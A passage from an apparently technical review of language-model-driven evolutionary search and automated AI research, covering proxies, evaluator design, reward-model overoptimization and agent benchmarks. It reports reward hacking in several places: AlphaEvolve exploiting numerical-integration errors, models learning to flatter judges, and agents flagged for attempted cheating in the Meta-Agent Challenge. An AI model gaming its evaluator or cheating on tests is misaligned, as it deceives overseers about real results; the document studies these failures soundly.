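where the $H_{4n}$ are standard polynomials called Hermite polynomials. The search chooses the coefficients $\alpha_n$. With $N=3$, mathematicians had already reached a limit of 0.3523. AlphaEvolve lowered it to 0.3521, and so did ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods.

Gideoni and colleagues then raised $N$ to 7 and rescaled the polynomials to avoid numerical problems. All three methods they tested now reached 0.3482 with the same budget, an improvement about 20 times as large as the earlier one.

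Georgiev and colleagues got further with AlphaEvolve by using Laguerre polynomials instead and searching over the positions of their double roots, where the polynomial touches zero without changing sign.

| Functions the search could use | Upper limit |
| --- | --- |
| Hermite, $N=3$ | 0.3521 |
| Hermite, $N=7$ | 0.3482 |
| Laguerre, 6 double roots | 0.3283 |
| Laguerre, 12 double roots | 0.3216 |

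Other mathematicians have announced a limit of 0.3102. Georgiev and colleagues suspect that their functions still have the wrong form for the best answer.

The step from 0.3521 to 0.3482 doesn't clearly show that the evaluator was the limiting factor. The verifier's code had to change to accept the longer sums, but this mainly let the search try functions it couldn't try before. The change didn't correct the old scores, because a function with $N=3$ has the same product under either version. Rescaling did improve the evaluator by making the calculation more reliable for longer sums, but it couldn't by itself have lowered the limit because it doesn't change which functions the sum can produce.

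Most of the credit therefore belongs to the people who restated the problem. None of the searches could have done this, because the formulation was fixed before the searches started.

A wider formulation can also need a stronger evaluator. In an early experiment on a related inequality, Georgiev and colleagues let AlphaEvolve propose any function. It kept producing highly irregular functions that got impossibly high scores by exploiting errors in the numerical integration. Because the evaluator couldn't score such functions reliably, they would now limit the search to step functions with fixed step sizes.

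### What do the user's hints add?

The person running the search can also give the model useful information. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to look for small Nikodym sets in a plane of $q^2$ points, whose coordinates come from a finite field (a number system with only $q$ elements). For every point in the plane, a Nikodym set contains all the other points of some line through that point.

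The researchers focused on values of $q$ that are squares of primes. Without hints, AlphaEvolve left out on the order of $q\log q$ points. They then told it that leaving out about $q^{3/2}$ points was possible, without saying how, and it eventually found several ways to do so. For $q=10{,}201$, ignoring constant factors, $q\log q$ is about 94,000 and $q^{3/2}$ is about 1.03 million.

In another problem, where lower values are better, AlphaEvolve couldn't beat the best known value of 2.6571 until researchers gave it code for a standard construction called a Singer difference set. It then reached 2.6390.

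ShinkaEvolve succeeded in one of three circle-packing runs without expert hints and in all three with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The hints included the best known sum of radii and a suggestion to put circles in the corners.

The same prompt made the two simple methods worse. Random sampling fell from 2.632 to 2.626, and sequential sampling from 2.63590 to 2.621. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that the hints were written to correct ShinkaEvolve's particular mistakes. If so, giving every method this prompt still favours ShinkaEvolve.

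The starting program can also matter. After an experiment with an unpromising starting program, Poudel and colleagues described evolution with a language model as a "local refiner". They recommended starting from a program whose structure already scores well. Their advice comes from searches for cache-compression rules, so it may not apply to every problem.

### Would a better model help more?

Georgiev and colleagues compared a cheap model with one that cost about 15 times as much per input token and 30 times as much per output token. On an easy problem, an inequality with a fast and precise evaluator, the cheap model needed about twice as many calls. If both models' calls were equally long, the cheap model reached the same result for about 7–13% of the cost. On the harder Nikodym problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions.

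A more capable model may need fewer calls to solve an easy problem, and it may find solutions to a hard one that a cheaper model can't. But Georgiev and colleagues saw mixtures of strong and cheap models do better than strong models alone, perhaps because the cheap models added variety.

Ellis and Castro found that general ability poorly predicted which model would do best. On polyomino packing with the greedy search, GPT-OSS-20B had a median score of 45.0, compared with 21.5 for Claude Opus 4.6. With EvoX, Claude did better than GPT-OSS-20B. But some models were too weak. Qwen-3.5-9B did not solve a knapsack problem in any of its 16 runs, although most combinations of model and method found the best possible answer.

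### An exact evaluator that wasn't enough

The kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, mathematicians knew of an arrangement with 592 spheres, and AlphaEvolve found one with 593. In the comparison by Gideoni and colleagues, ShinkaEvolve reached only 402, and both simple methods reached 438.

A computer can check such an arrangement exactly, so noise doesn't explain these results. The searches fell more than 150 spheres short of an arrangement mathematicians already knew because they never produced a candidate nearly as good.

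A different score might have helped them get closer. Counting the spheres in a valid arrangement gives no credit when one more sphere almost fits. For AlphaEvolve, Georgiev and colleagues fixed the number of spheres, gave each a radius of 1, and penalized overlaps with

$$\sum_{i<j}\max(0,\,2-d_{ij}),$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the centres of spheres $i$ and $j$. The penalty falls as the overlaps shrink and reaches zero when the arrangement is valid. AlphaEvolve probably also had a larger budget and more expert help, so we can't tell how much this score contributed.

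### What do the gains consist of?

Final scores don't show which factor produced an improvement. Pelleriti and colleagues looked at individual edits in their 121 recorded searches and had a language model sort them into nine types. The most common type was changing numerical settings. Edits that replaced a core part of the algorithm were less common, but their odds of raising the score were 1.55 times those of other edits. Edits that made the code more efficient had 1.61 times the odds of other edits.

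Pelleriti and colleagues then tested how much of the gain could come from settings alone. They took programs from the middle of runs on mathematical problems and let a standard optimizer adjust the numbers, with 24 evaluations per program. This improved 22 of 36 programs. In 15 cases they compared the retuned program with the final result of the same run, and it matched or beat that result in 13. One search reached 0.521 after 100 iterations, but retuning one of its intermediate programs gave 0.886.

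The evaluator was the same in both cases, so it would already have scored the better settings higher. The search hadn't found them, which makes the search method more likely than the evaluator to be the limit late in these runs. The optimizer started from program structures that the search had already produced, so this doesn't mean that tuning could replace evolution.

Retuning can produce a real gain without introducing a new idea. If a different cooling rate helps a program find a valid packing with a larger sum of radii, the packing is better, and a user who only wants the packing has no reason to care how the program found it. The difference between retuning and a new idea matters when someone claims that the search has discovered a new algorithm.

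Many edits also undid earlier ones. Pelleriti and colleagues report that about 30% of added lines were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same lineage. According to an appendix, this figure also counts lines that differ only in their numbers, and changes to comments and spacing, so the share of exact matches may be lower.

In one run, the search changed a cooling rate from 0.99992 to 0.99988, restored the old value within five iterations, then deleted and restored it again. The two values are so similar that their scores may differ by less than the noise, in which case an optimizer would also have trouble choosing between them. But the model may also have lacked a record of what it had already tried. Running each candidate more times would reduce the noise in its average score, and a record of deleted code would help the model avoid repeating earlier changes.

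### When each factor limits the search

To find the limiting factor, Ellis and Castro separate the generator (the model or models), the assessor (the evaluator), the search mechanism and the budget. The generator ceiling is the highest score the generator could reach with any prompt, and the system ceiling is the highest it could reach with the prompts that a particular search method can build.

If the generator ceiling is below the target, the user needs a different generator. If only the system ceiling is too low, a different search method should help. If both are high enough, the search needs a larger budget. The evaluator is the limiting factor when candidates of different quality get the same score.

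Nobody can measure these ceilings directly, so users have to compare runs that differ in one factor. The framework also relies on measured scores, so a search that exploits its evaluator and then stops improving would look finished even if its true quality were poor. Finally, the framework has no separate category for the formulation. When every method reached 0.3521 on the uncertainty inequality, the model would have seemed near its ceiling, but a wider set of functions helped.

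The evidence in this section suggests some additions:

| Likely limit | What a user would see | What to change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Errors in the score | Winners lose much of their gain on fresh tests or inspection | More runs, more tests or better checks |
| Too little guidance | Clearly different attempts get the same score | Partial credit or more detailed feedback |
| Formulation | Different models and methods stop at the same score | The set of allowed candidates |
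| Search method | Another method, or simple retuning, does better with the same model and evaluator | How the search chooses parents and settings |
| Model or hints | A stronger model or a short hint finds solutions that long runs had missed | The model, prompt or starting program |
| Budget | Scores on fresh tests are still rising when the run ends | The number of candidates |

A search can meet several of these conditions at once, and the limiting factor can change during the search. With an exact check and a well-chosen formulation, a better model may help most at first, and tuning may help most later. In a noisy search, the same model may be adequate until the remaining gains are smaller than the errors in the scores. After that, more candidates will mostly add false improvements unless the evaluator also improves.

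## What can stand in for a cheap check?

*Janus* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives two extremes of how long a result can take to check. A computer verifies AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication method in less than a millisecond, but charging and discharging a battery cell 100 times takes about four days. When each check takes days, a search that needs thousands of scores has to rely on a proxy, a faster measure used in place of the quality that matters.

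| Proxy | What it measures | How to calibrate it | How a search can break it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulator | Behaviour under simplified rules and chosen conditions | Compare its predictions with real measurements | By finding designs that work only because of the simplifications |
| Model fitted to past experiments | Features that went with good results in the past | Fit it to some experiments and test it on others | By moving to designs unlike any in the data |
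| Language model as judge | Which candidate a model prefers after reading about it | Compare its choices with known outcomes or expert opinion | By producing whatever the model overrates, such as length or a confident tone |
| People as judges | Which candidate looks better to them | Compare their choices with known outcomes and with each other | By producing candidates that look better than they are |

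### How much does a weak proxy help?

Suppose true quality follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the proxy's score is also normal and has a correlation of $r$ with true quality. The earlier formula for the winner's real gain, in which $m(n)$ is the expected highest of $n$ standard normal draws, then becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[Q_{\text{best}}]=r\,m(n).$$

For $r=0.3$ and $n=1{,}000$, the expected gain is $0.3\times3.24$, or about 0.97 standard deviations.

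A perfect test of four random candidates would give about 1.03, so screening a thousand candidates with this proxy does roughly as well as four real tests. That can still save time if each real test takes four days. But adding candidates soon helps very little. To match ten perfect tests, which give 1.54, the proxy would have to screen about four million candidates. Raising $r$ from 0.3 to 0.6 would help more, because it would double the gain to 1.94 with only the original thousand candidates.

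### Why can the highest scores mislead?

The formula assumes that a higher score is always better news. Whether that holds for very high scores depends on how often the proxy makes very large errors. Let the score be $S=Q+E$, where true quality $Q$ is normal with standard deviation $t$ and the error $E$ is independent of it. For a candidate with a very high score, the expected true quality is roughly as follows:

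| Chance of an error of size $x$ falls like | Expected true quality at a very high score $S$ | As $S$ rises |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $e^{-x^2/(2s^2)}$ (normal) | $\dfrac{t^2}{t^2+s^2}\,S$ | Keeps rising |
| $e^{-x/b}$ (exponential) | $t^2/b$ | Levels off |
| $1/x^k$ (power law) | $k\,t^2/S$ | Falls towards zero |

In the last row, large errors are much more common than equally large gains, so an extremely high score is almost certainly due to error. With $t=1$ and $k=4$, a candidate that scores 10 has an expected true quality of about 0.4, and one that scores 100 has 0.04. A larger search finds higher scores, so past some point, expanding the search makes it select worse candidates.

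In this model, the winner's expected quality never drops below average, because the error is unrelated to true quality. It can drop below average if whatever raises the score also lowers true quality. Liu and colleagues give an example with green fluorescent protein, which biologists have measured in many variants. They trained a proxy on variants close to the natural protein and then searched more widely. As the search moved away from the training data, the predicted score of its chosen variants rose to about 5.6, while their measured fluorescence fell to about 2.9.

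The best-known measurements of this effect come from language-model training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao and colleagues (2022) used one model in place of human opinion as the "gold" standard. They trained proxy models to imitate its preferences, then selected answers by the proxies' scores. The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

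They described the result using KL divergence, which measures how far selection has shifted the distribution of answers. Choosing the best of $n$ gives a divergence of $\log n-(n-1)/n$. If $d$ is its square root, their curve for the gold score is

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. The $\alpha d$ term roughly matches the normal case, since $m(n)$ also grows about like the square root of $\log n$. The other term describes over-optimization.

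If the gold score peaks at $d=2$, which corresponds to the best of about 150 answers, overshooting a little does almost no harm. The best of 1,000 would still have 95% of the peak gain, but the best of a million would have only 38%.

An evolutionary search can overshoot a lot because every round starts from earlier winners. Choosing the best of 100 candidates once gives a divergence of about 3.6, so ten rounds could add up to 36. Reaching 36 in a single round would take more than $10^{16}$ candidates, whereas the ten rounds evaluate only 1,000. Later edits can undo earlier ones, so 36 is an upper limit, but it suggests that the number of candidates understates how strongly an evolutionary search optimizes its proxy.

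Over-optimization can occur without a separate proxy model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports similar curves for methods that train a language model directly on preferences, although it used GPT-4's judgments as the measure of true quality.

More recent work relates the useful amount of search to the amount of data behind the proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, consider a proxy built from $M$ comparisons between pairs of answers. If answers have independent, normally distributed true qualities with standard deviation $\sigma$, the real gain is at most

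$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence and $p$ is the share of answers relevant to a given question. The reasoning behind the second limit is simple. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, and they provide no information about any others, so the proxy can't do better than find the best relevant answer among those $2M$.

With $p=1$ and 1,000 comparisons, the limit is 3.9 standard deviations, and choosing from more than about 5,400 candidates can't raise it. A million comparisons raise the limit only to 5.4. These limits are for an ideal proxy, and a weak one will gain much less. The independence assumption also rules out learning about one answer from a similar one, but most proxies for programs are supposed to work that way.

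Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted shape with up to 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter model as the gold standard and much smaller models as proxies. The formula fitted well, with an $R^2$ of 97–99%. But the test covered small models imitating a large one, and a proxy for battery life or drug response may make different errors.

### How does a staged design work?

A proxy is more useful when better tests follow it. Suppose a battery team screens 1,000 charging schedules with a fitted formula, runs a detailed simulation of the top 50, and tests the top five on real cells. The formula has a correlation of 0.3 with true quality and the simulation 0.7. Their errors are normal and independent, and the real test is exact. The expected true quality of the final choice, in standard deviations above average, is then approximately:

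| Procedure | Real tests | Winner's true quality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Formula picks one of 1,000 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Real tests of five random schedules | 5 | 1.2 |
| Formula picks five of 1,000, then real tests | 5 | 2.0 |
| Simulation picks five of 50 random schedules, then real tests | 5 | 2.1 |
| All three stages | 5 | 2.6 |
| Real tests of all 1,000 | 1,000 | 3.2 |

The full design gets about 80% of the possible gain with 0.5% of the real tests. The 50 schedules that pass the formula average 0.6 in true quality, and the five that then pass the simulation average 1.7. The last test finds the best of those five.

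The formula filters out most of the outstanding schedules. The best of the 1,000 has only about a 24% chance of reaching the simulation. Schedules that exploit a flaw in the formula can also displace good ones. If there are 20 of them, they take 20 of the 50 places in the simulation and leave only 30 for schedules that don't exploit the flaw.

If the best schedule reached the simulation, it would pass about three times in four. The bigger danger is an error that both stages share. For example, if the team fitted the formula to old simulations, any heating effect missing from the simulator will also be missing from the formula, and all five finalists could overheat.

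The real tests would catch that, but they also have gaps. A test of a hundred cycles can't show a failure that begins at cycle 800, and a test on single cells won't show how heat builds up in a pack. The calculation treats the last stage as exact, but real experiments rarely are.

The team can use the results to improve the formula for the next round, but they come only from schedules that the formula scored highly. Among the 50 that passed, the formula's correlation with true quality drops from 0.3 to about 0.12, because their scores are so similar. Even with exact results for all 50, the standard error of that correlation would be about 0.14, so a useful formula could look worthless. The team also can't tell from these results how many good schedules the formula rejected.

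Testing some schedules regardless of their scores solves both problems. Replacing the fifth finalist with a random schedule in the real tests lowers the winner's expected quality by less than 0.1 standard deviations. One random result is weak evidence, but a team can collect one per round. The team can also run the simulation on a larger random sample to measure how well the formula predicts the simulation, though this would not show how well either predicts real batteries.

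### Janus: refitting proxies to new results

Janus automates this kind of recalibration. A language model writes each proxy as a small program, with equations and conditions that make sense for the task, and the system fits its adjustable numbers to earlier results from an expensive evaluator. The search then repeats these steps:

1. The model proposes new candidates, and a group of proxies scores them.
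2. The system sends some candidates to the expensive evaluator. It favours those with high predicted scores, but also considers how uncertain the prediction is and how unusual the code is. From time to time it sends a new candidate without ranking it at all.
3. Only a candidate that passes the expensive evaluation can become a parent or the new best program.
4. The system refits the proxies to the new results, and the model writes changed versions of the better proxies.

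Step 3 limits the damage from a bad proxy. It can waste expensive evaluations, but its own score never makes a program a parent.

Janus judges proxies mainly by whether they put the best programs near the top of their rankings. It also keeps a separate record for each proxy in each group of similar programs. After a proxy has helped choose $n$ programs from a group, its credit there is

$$(1-a)\times\text{general accuracy}+a\times\text{record in this group},\qquad a=\frac{n}{n+\kappa}.$$

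The constant $\kappa$ sets how quickly weight shifts to the local record. If $\kappa$ were 5, for example, the local record would have half the weight after five results. A proxy that was accurate on early programs therefore loses influence if it predicts newer ones poorly.

Liu and colleagues tested Janus on five tasks, with three runs per method. The table shows how many resource-intensive evaluations each method needed to reach 99% of the ordinary search's final improvement.

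| Task | Ordinary search | Janus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Battery charging | 82 | 32 |
| Network queues | 222 | 100 |
| Splitting light by wavelength | 48 | 40 |
| Chemical reactor control | 15 | 3 |
| Perishable stock | 29 | 5 |

Savings averaged 59% and ranged from 17% to 83%. Janus used 1.8 to 4.5 times as many language-model tokens per expensive evaluation, which is worthwhile only if evaluations cost much more than tokens. In three tasks, its evolved proxies ranked 40 later candidates more accurately than the original proxies did, even after the system refitted both to the same results.

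All five expensive evaluators are simulators. The battery evaluator simulates 30 cycles at three temperatures, then uses a fitted formula to predict the battery's lifetime from those cycles. If the simulator has a flaw that programs can exploit, Janus will fit its proxies to the flawed scores and may find the exploit sooner. The experiments show that Janus can reduce the number of expensive evaluations, but they don't test whether its winning programs work on real batteries.

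Some of the final scores may also contain error from the choice of test cases. The stock evaluator, for example, uses the same 36 simulated histories every time, and the search picks its winner by those scores.

### Choosing an evaluator by vote

*MEMENTO* (Sygkounas, Aregbede and colleagues, 2026) also has a language model write its evaluators, but it uses models' votes to choose among them. It evolved programs that control robots. In one task, a simulated arm had to solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with four cubes, which takes at least 15 moves. In the other, a simulated household robot had to put an apple in the microwave, switch it on and put bread in the fridge.

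The simulator can detect whether a robot has finished, but early programs almost never finish, so this check gives the search little guidance. MEMENTO therefore looks for an evaluator that gives partial credit. It runs the first control program ten times, and a language model writes eight evaluators that score those runs. A language model then compares the evaluators ten times, and the one with the most votes becomes the starting point for eight new versions. After five rounds, MEMENTO uses the winning evaluator, unchanged, for the whole search.

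The final programs solved the puzzle in 97% of runs and the household task in every run. When Sygkounas and colleagues used one model-written evaluator without the five rounds of revision, no program finished either task. The full system also wrote many more evaluators, so this comparison doesn't show that the votes themselves worked. A fairer test would keep the same evaluators and pick one at random in each round.

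The search never used the simulator's own success check, so that check works as a held-out test of the evaluator. Across 54 selected programs per task, the evaluator's scores correlated with success rates at 0.92 on one task and 0.87 on the other. These correlations may be inflated because many of the programs come from successive rounds of the same searches, in which both numbers tend to rise. Partial credit could also be misleading. One version of the search reached 0.55 on the puzzle without ever solving it.

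A more serious limitation is that the models voted after seeing only the first program's runs. MEMENTO has no way to correct the evaluator if a later program finds an exploit. Sygkounas and colleagues suggest revising the evaluator during the search but haven't tested this.

They tested the best puzzle program on a real robot arm, after adjusting a few settings for the new equipment. It succeeded in nine of ten trials (95% confidence interval about 55% to 99.7%). Varying the cubes' masses, the contact forces and the sensor errors in the simulator during the search probably helped, because a program that relied on one exact set of physical values would have scored badly.

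*Scientific discovery as meta-optimization* (Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra, 2026) used agreement between evaluators instead of votes in a search for fast 3-SAT solvers. 3-SAT is a logic puzzle that involves finding true-or-false values that satisfy many short conditions. Testing a solver on large puzzles takes a long time, and a solver that is fast on small puzzles may become very slow on larger ones.

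A language model wrote most of the 42 scoring rules, which convert a solver's test results into one number. Rules whose rankings agreed more with the others got more weight in the combined ranking. This helped in at least one case. An expert's rule ranked one solver second out of 414 because its times on small puzzles followed a very smooth curve, although nobody had tested it on puzzles with more than 320 variables. The combined ranking put that solver 172nd.

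But rules can agree and still be wrong. If 22 of the 42 rules were near-copies, each would agree almost perfectly with most of the other rules and get a high weight, even if all 22 shared a flaw. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this problem. A supervising model could lower the weight of suspicious rules, but the same model had written them.

The fastest solver they measured came from a search that used only the expert's rule. A second search with that rule did much worse, solving puzzles of up to 640 variables instead of 2,560. A comparable search with the combined ranking solved puzzles of up to 1,280 variables. With so few runs, we can't tell which approach usually finds better solvers.

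The three systems differ in what can correct a bad evaluator:

| System | What decides which evaluator to trust | Can later results correct it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Janus | Accuracy on results from an expensive simulator | Yes, throughout the search |
| MEMENTO | Votes by a language model | No, it stays frozen |
| Zhang and colleagues' search | Agreement between scoring rules, plus a supervising model | Partly, because new solvers and rules can change the weights |

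Janus is the safest of the three if its simulator is good, because an inaccurate proxy loses influence. MEMENTO's method may still be useful when every early attempt fails, since a proxy can't learn to rank programs that all get the same result.

### A simulator checked in production

The best evidence that a simulator can replace direct tests comes from AlphaEvolve's work on Google's data centres. The scheduler decides which machine runs each new job. A bad choice can strand resources, for example by filling a machine's memory while many of its processors are idle. Novikov and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to evolve a short formula that ranks the available machines for each job.

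Trying every candidate on live machines would have been slow and risky, so the evaluator replayed records of past jobs in a simulator. The team then tested the winning formula on more recent jobs that the search hadn't used, before Google put it into production. Measurements across Google's data centres agreed with the simulator. On average, the formula recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources, which would otherwise be stranded.

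The production results weren't used to choose the formula, so selection bias can't explain them. The check mattered because the gain is small. If the simulator's errors had differed by even 1% between formulas, the search could easily have picked one with no real benefit.

This was probably an easy case for a simulator, because the records show what each job needed and checking whether a job fits on a machine is simple arithmetic. A change that affects people's behaviour, such as a new price for computing time, would be harder to simulate because the old records wouldn't show how users would respond. The production test covered only the winning formula, so it doesn't show how accurate the simulator was for the rejected ones.

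### When the main score is a judgement

For a research idea or an essay, there may be no simulator and no useful past data, so the search has to rely on a judge's opinion. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reviews what happens when language models train on such judgements. Models learn to write longer answers, agree with the user and sound authoritative, because human judges often reward these features. A model judge is cheaper than human judges, but it has blind spots of its own.

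The simplest way to calibrate a judge is to show it pairs of candidates whose real outcomes are known. In the normal case, a judge whose scores have a correlation of $r$ with true quality picks the better of two random candidates with probability

$$\frac12+\frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}.$$

A judge with $r=0.3$ picks the better idea in about 60% of pairs. Testing it on roughly 150 pairs gives an 80% chance of distinguishing it from a coin toss. The pairs also need to resemble what the search produces, since a judge that does well on ordinary ideas may do badly on ideas that a search has optimized to score well with it.

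If any real outcomes exist, fitting a proxy to them may work better than having a language model estimate scores. Liu and colleagues tested a version of their search in which a language model read up to 50 earlier programs with their results and predicted each new program's score. Its average improvement over the course of the search was smaller than Janus's on all five tasks, and it used about eight times as many tokens.

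Some systems use model judgements as their main score. *EvoSci* (2026) describes a system for generating research ideas and a tournament for comparing them. A model is shown two ideas, is told that a top AI conference accepted one and rejected the other, and must pick the accepted one. The winner gets a point, and ideas are ranked by their total points over five rounds. An idea with a 60% chance of winning each comparison would average 3 points and one with a 50% chance would average 2.5, but luck alone gives the difference between their scores a standard deviation of about 1.6. The score also measures only which ideas sound acceptable to the model.

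Google's AI co-scientist, now called Co-Scientist, uses a larger tournament to rank scientific hypotheses. Several copies of a language model, each with its own role, propose hypotheses, criticise them and debate them in pairs. The results determine each hypothesis's Elo rating, a system borrowed from chess. If two hypotheses have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected chance that A wins is

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}.$$

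A lead of 100 points means an expected win rate of 64%. The system develops the better hypotheses further and enters the new versions in the tournament.

Longer tournaments make the ratings more precise, but they don't remove the judge's biases. Suppose that, across hypotheses, true quality has a standard deviation of 1 and the judge's bias (say, towards familiar mechanisms) has a standard deviation of 2, and that a single judgement adds noise with a standard deviation of 2. The correlation between one judgement and true quality is then $1/\sqrt{1+4+4}$, or 0.33. Unlimited debate would remove the noise but raise the correlation only to $1/\sqrt{1+4}$, or 0.45. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, makes the same criticism of Elo tournaments and treats laboratory tests as the outside check they need.

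Some of Co-Scientist's suggestions were tested in the laboratory. AACR's *Eye on AI* (2026) reports that Google's researchers had it suggest approved drugs that might also treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Nature Asia reports that it also proposed drug combinations. In the laboratory, some of the suggested drugs inhibited leukaemia cells at concentrations that doctors could realistically use.

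This is much better evidence than a high Elo rating, because a persuasive argument can't change how cells respond to a drug. But a drug that works on cells in a dish may fail in patients, where it also has to reach the cancer and spare healthy tissue. Li (2026) argues in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* that such tests support a hypothesis only under the conditions tested, and don't establish a treatment or a general biological mechanism.

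The tests also provide little evidence about whether the tournament is a good way to choose hypotheses. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) notes that researchers regularly use their own judgement to direct Co-Scientist, so they may deserve some of the credit. It also describes the published hypotheses as largely straightforward claims that a particular drug will work for a particular disease. To judge the tournament's choices, we would need to know how often other plausible drugs pass the same test.

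A direct test of the ranking would mix in some low-ranked or randomly chosen hypotheses, and the laboratory would not know which were which. The test would need more than a handful of hypotheses. If three of five top-ranked drugs worked and only one of five random ones did, a difference at least that large would still occur by chance about 26% of the time. If all five top-ranked drugs worked and one random one did, the probability would be about 2%.

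## What happens when automated search is applied to AI research?

A computer can check within minutes whether an edit makes a program faster or helps a small model predict text. Finding out whether a new training method still helps in a full-sized run takes much longer, and other researchers usually have to judge whether a finding is correct and worth having. AI research therefore involves both quick checks and slow, resource-intensive ones, often within a single project.

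Karpathy's autoresearch kept to quick evaluations, with a score every five minutes. In most of the studies below, the AI can't see the tests that decide the final result. Several studies give one coding agent (a language model that can edit files and run commands) some hours to improve something however it likes, instead of using evolutionary search. Like evolutionary search, such an agent keeps changes that score well, so it can make the same mistakes, but it usually sees far fewer scores.

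### Improving a training algorithm

Chi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI-Bench*, gave coding agents ten research repositories, each with a training algorithm to improve. An agent had four hours on one GPU and could use a low-compute proxy without limit. Its code then ran from scratch for up to 12 hours, and a hidden evaluator scored the resulting model. The test was therefore staged, with only one candidate reaching the full training run.

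Scores run from 0 (a model with no information about the task) to 1 (the best possible result), and the repository's own algorithm scores 0.1. The 290 attempts averaged 0.166, but 124 of them (43%) scored below 0.1.

That 43% overstates the harm the agents did. It includes 19 attempts that produced no usable model. Of the other 105, about 70 scored between 0.095 and 0.1, nearly tying with the original algorithm. On one task, the original algorithm's model answered 43.6% of AIME questions correctly, so an attempt with 43.2% counts as worse. Each of these percentages comes from 32 answers to each of 60 questions, and the randomness of the answers alone could add a standard deviation of up to 1.1 percentage points. Each combination of model and settings also had only one attempt per task. Some of the narrow wins are probably ties too.

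Success varied a lot between tasks. The table counts attempts that beat the original algorithm, leaving out ties after rounding:

| Task | What the agent could measure | What decided the score | Successes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average 72 image models into one | Accuracy on 2,000 images | Accuracy on 10,000 images | 28 of 29 |
| Remove 70% of a model's weights | Prediction of validation text | Prediction of test text | 27 of 29 |
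| Train a model to judge answers | 512 comparisons | 2,985 comparisons, including those 512 | 8 of 29 |
| Train a small model to imitate a larger one | An easier maths benchmark | AIME 2024 and 2025 | 5 of 29 |

Most attempts at the third task failed even though it had a proxy that resembles the final test, so such a proxy isn't enough. The first two tasks are different because their original recipes involve no training. An agent could try a complete method many times in its four hours, whereas a full run of either of the other two tasks can take three times that long.

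One agent on the averaging task built a faster test rig that cut each evaluation from about 190 seconds to 0.38 seconds. Its two best methods then scored 0.7025 and 0.7020 on the 2,000 images, a difference of one image. Evaluations were much scarcer elsewhere. Agents in OpenAI's Codex ran a median of 4 evaluations in four hours at the lowest reasoning setting and 16 at the highest.

A high score also doesn't always mean that an agent has improved the kind of algorithm it started with. One repository trains a model by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) to solve Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. The agents that reached a perfect score generated puzzles, labelled each step with the best move, and trained the model to copy those moves. This is a sensible way to solve Sokoban, and the rules allowed it, but it needs a source of correct moves, which most reinforcement learning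 problems lack.

Sokoban has a large effect on the averages. The best configuration, Claude Opus 5 at medium effort, averaged 0.288 over all ten tasks but only 0.209 over the other nine.

Chi and colleagues also had a language model sort the submissions by what they changed. Of 263 submissions, 141 changed only things like training time and settings, and averaged 0.126. The 122 that changed how the model learns averaged 0.226, or 0.182 without Sokoban. Stronger models changed the learning method more often, so the difference in averages doesn't show that a weaker model would gain as much by attempting the same kind of change.

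### Building and improving other agents

In *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent has 12 or 24 hours to build another agent that solves maths, science or programming tasks. It can test the new agent on a development set, but a separate test set determines the result. This setup also uses a single coding agent rather than an evolving population. Each of 39 combinations of model and task type had three runs.

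Only five of the 39 beat the human baseline on average, and some of those leads are tiny. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 55.7% on competitive programming against the baseline's 55.5%, and its three runs ranged from 50.8% to 58.5%. Two of the leads are at least 2.5 standard errors, but they are the largest of 39 comparisons with three runs each. For the maths, science and competitive programming tasks, the "human baseline" seems to be a minimal agent with standard prompts, which makes the failures to beat it more striking.

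The repeated runs separate noise in the scores from luck in the design. The baseline is the same program in every run, so its scores vary only through noise, but the coding agent builds a new program each time, so its scores also vary with the design. On SWE-bench, Claude Opus 4.6's programs scored 60.0%, 51.2% and 21.6%, a standard deviation of 20 points, compared with 3 for the better baseline. Noise as large as the baseline's would explain only about 2% of the agent's variance. Three runs give a rough estimate, but a user who ran this agent once could easily get a program that scores less than half as high as its best.

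Lu and colleagues found that the number of evaluations an agent requested hardly predicted its final score. Agents that worked longer overall and waited longer between evaluations did better. Thinking may help more than testing, or better models may just think more. The best programs for the reasoning tasks generated answers in parallel and took a majority vote, much like the simple scaffold that beat the evolved ones in Gideoni and colleagues' experiment.

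An auditing agent flagged five runs for attempted cheating. None of the attempts raised a test score, because the test answers were in a separate container. GPT-5.3-Codex's flagged run on SWE-bench scored 6%, while its other two runs scored about 41%. A search that selected programs by development score might have kept such a program.

*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports larger gains from a similar loop. A model repeatedly revises one harness using results from 160 visible tasks, and the final version runs on 448 others. The starting harness, which could do little more than run shell commands, scored 29.7. GPT-5.6 Sol raised this to 46.3, close to the 47.5 of a human-built harness. About four-fifths of the gain came from information-search tasks, while the gain on office work was only 3.2 points.

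The hidden tasks rule out simple overfitting to the visible ones. However, Huang and colleagues had selected both sets to contain tasks where a better harness improves results, so gains on ordinary tasks would probably be smaller. They tested for this using harnesses that four models had evolved earlier. Three of those models took the top three places in the ranking, and the fourth wasn't ranked. These three may be the best models, but the selection could also have favoured tasks that suit the way they build harnesses.

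More rounds didn't keep improving the results. The models tended to find good structures early and make harmful changes later, even though they had access to validation scores throughout.

### Can a score predict good descendants?

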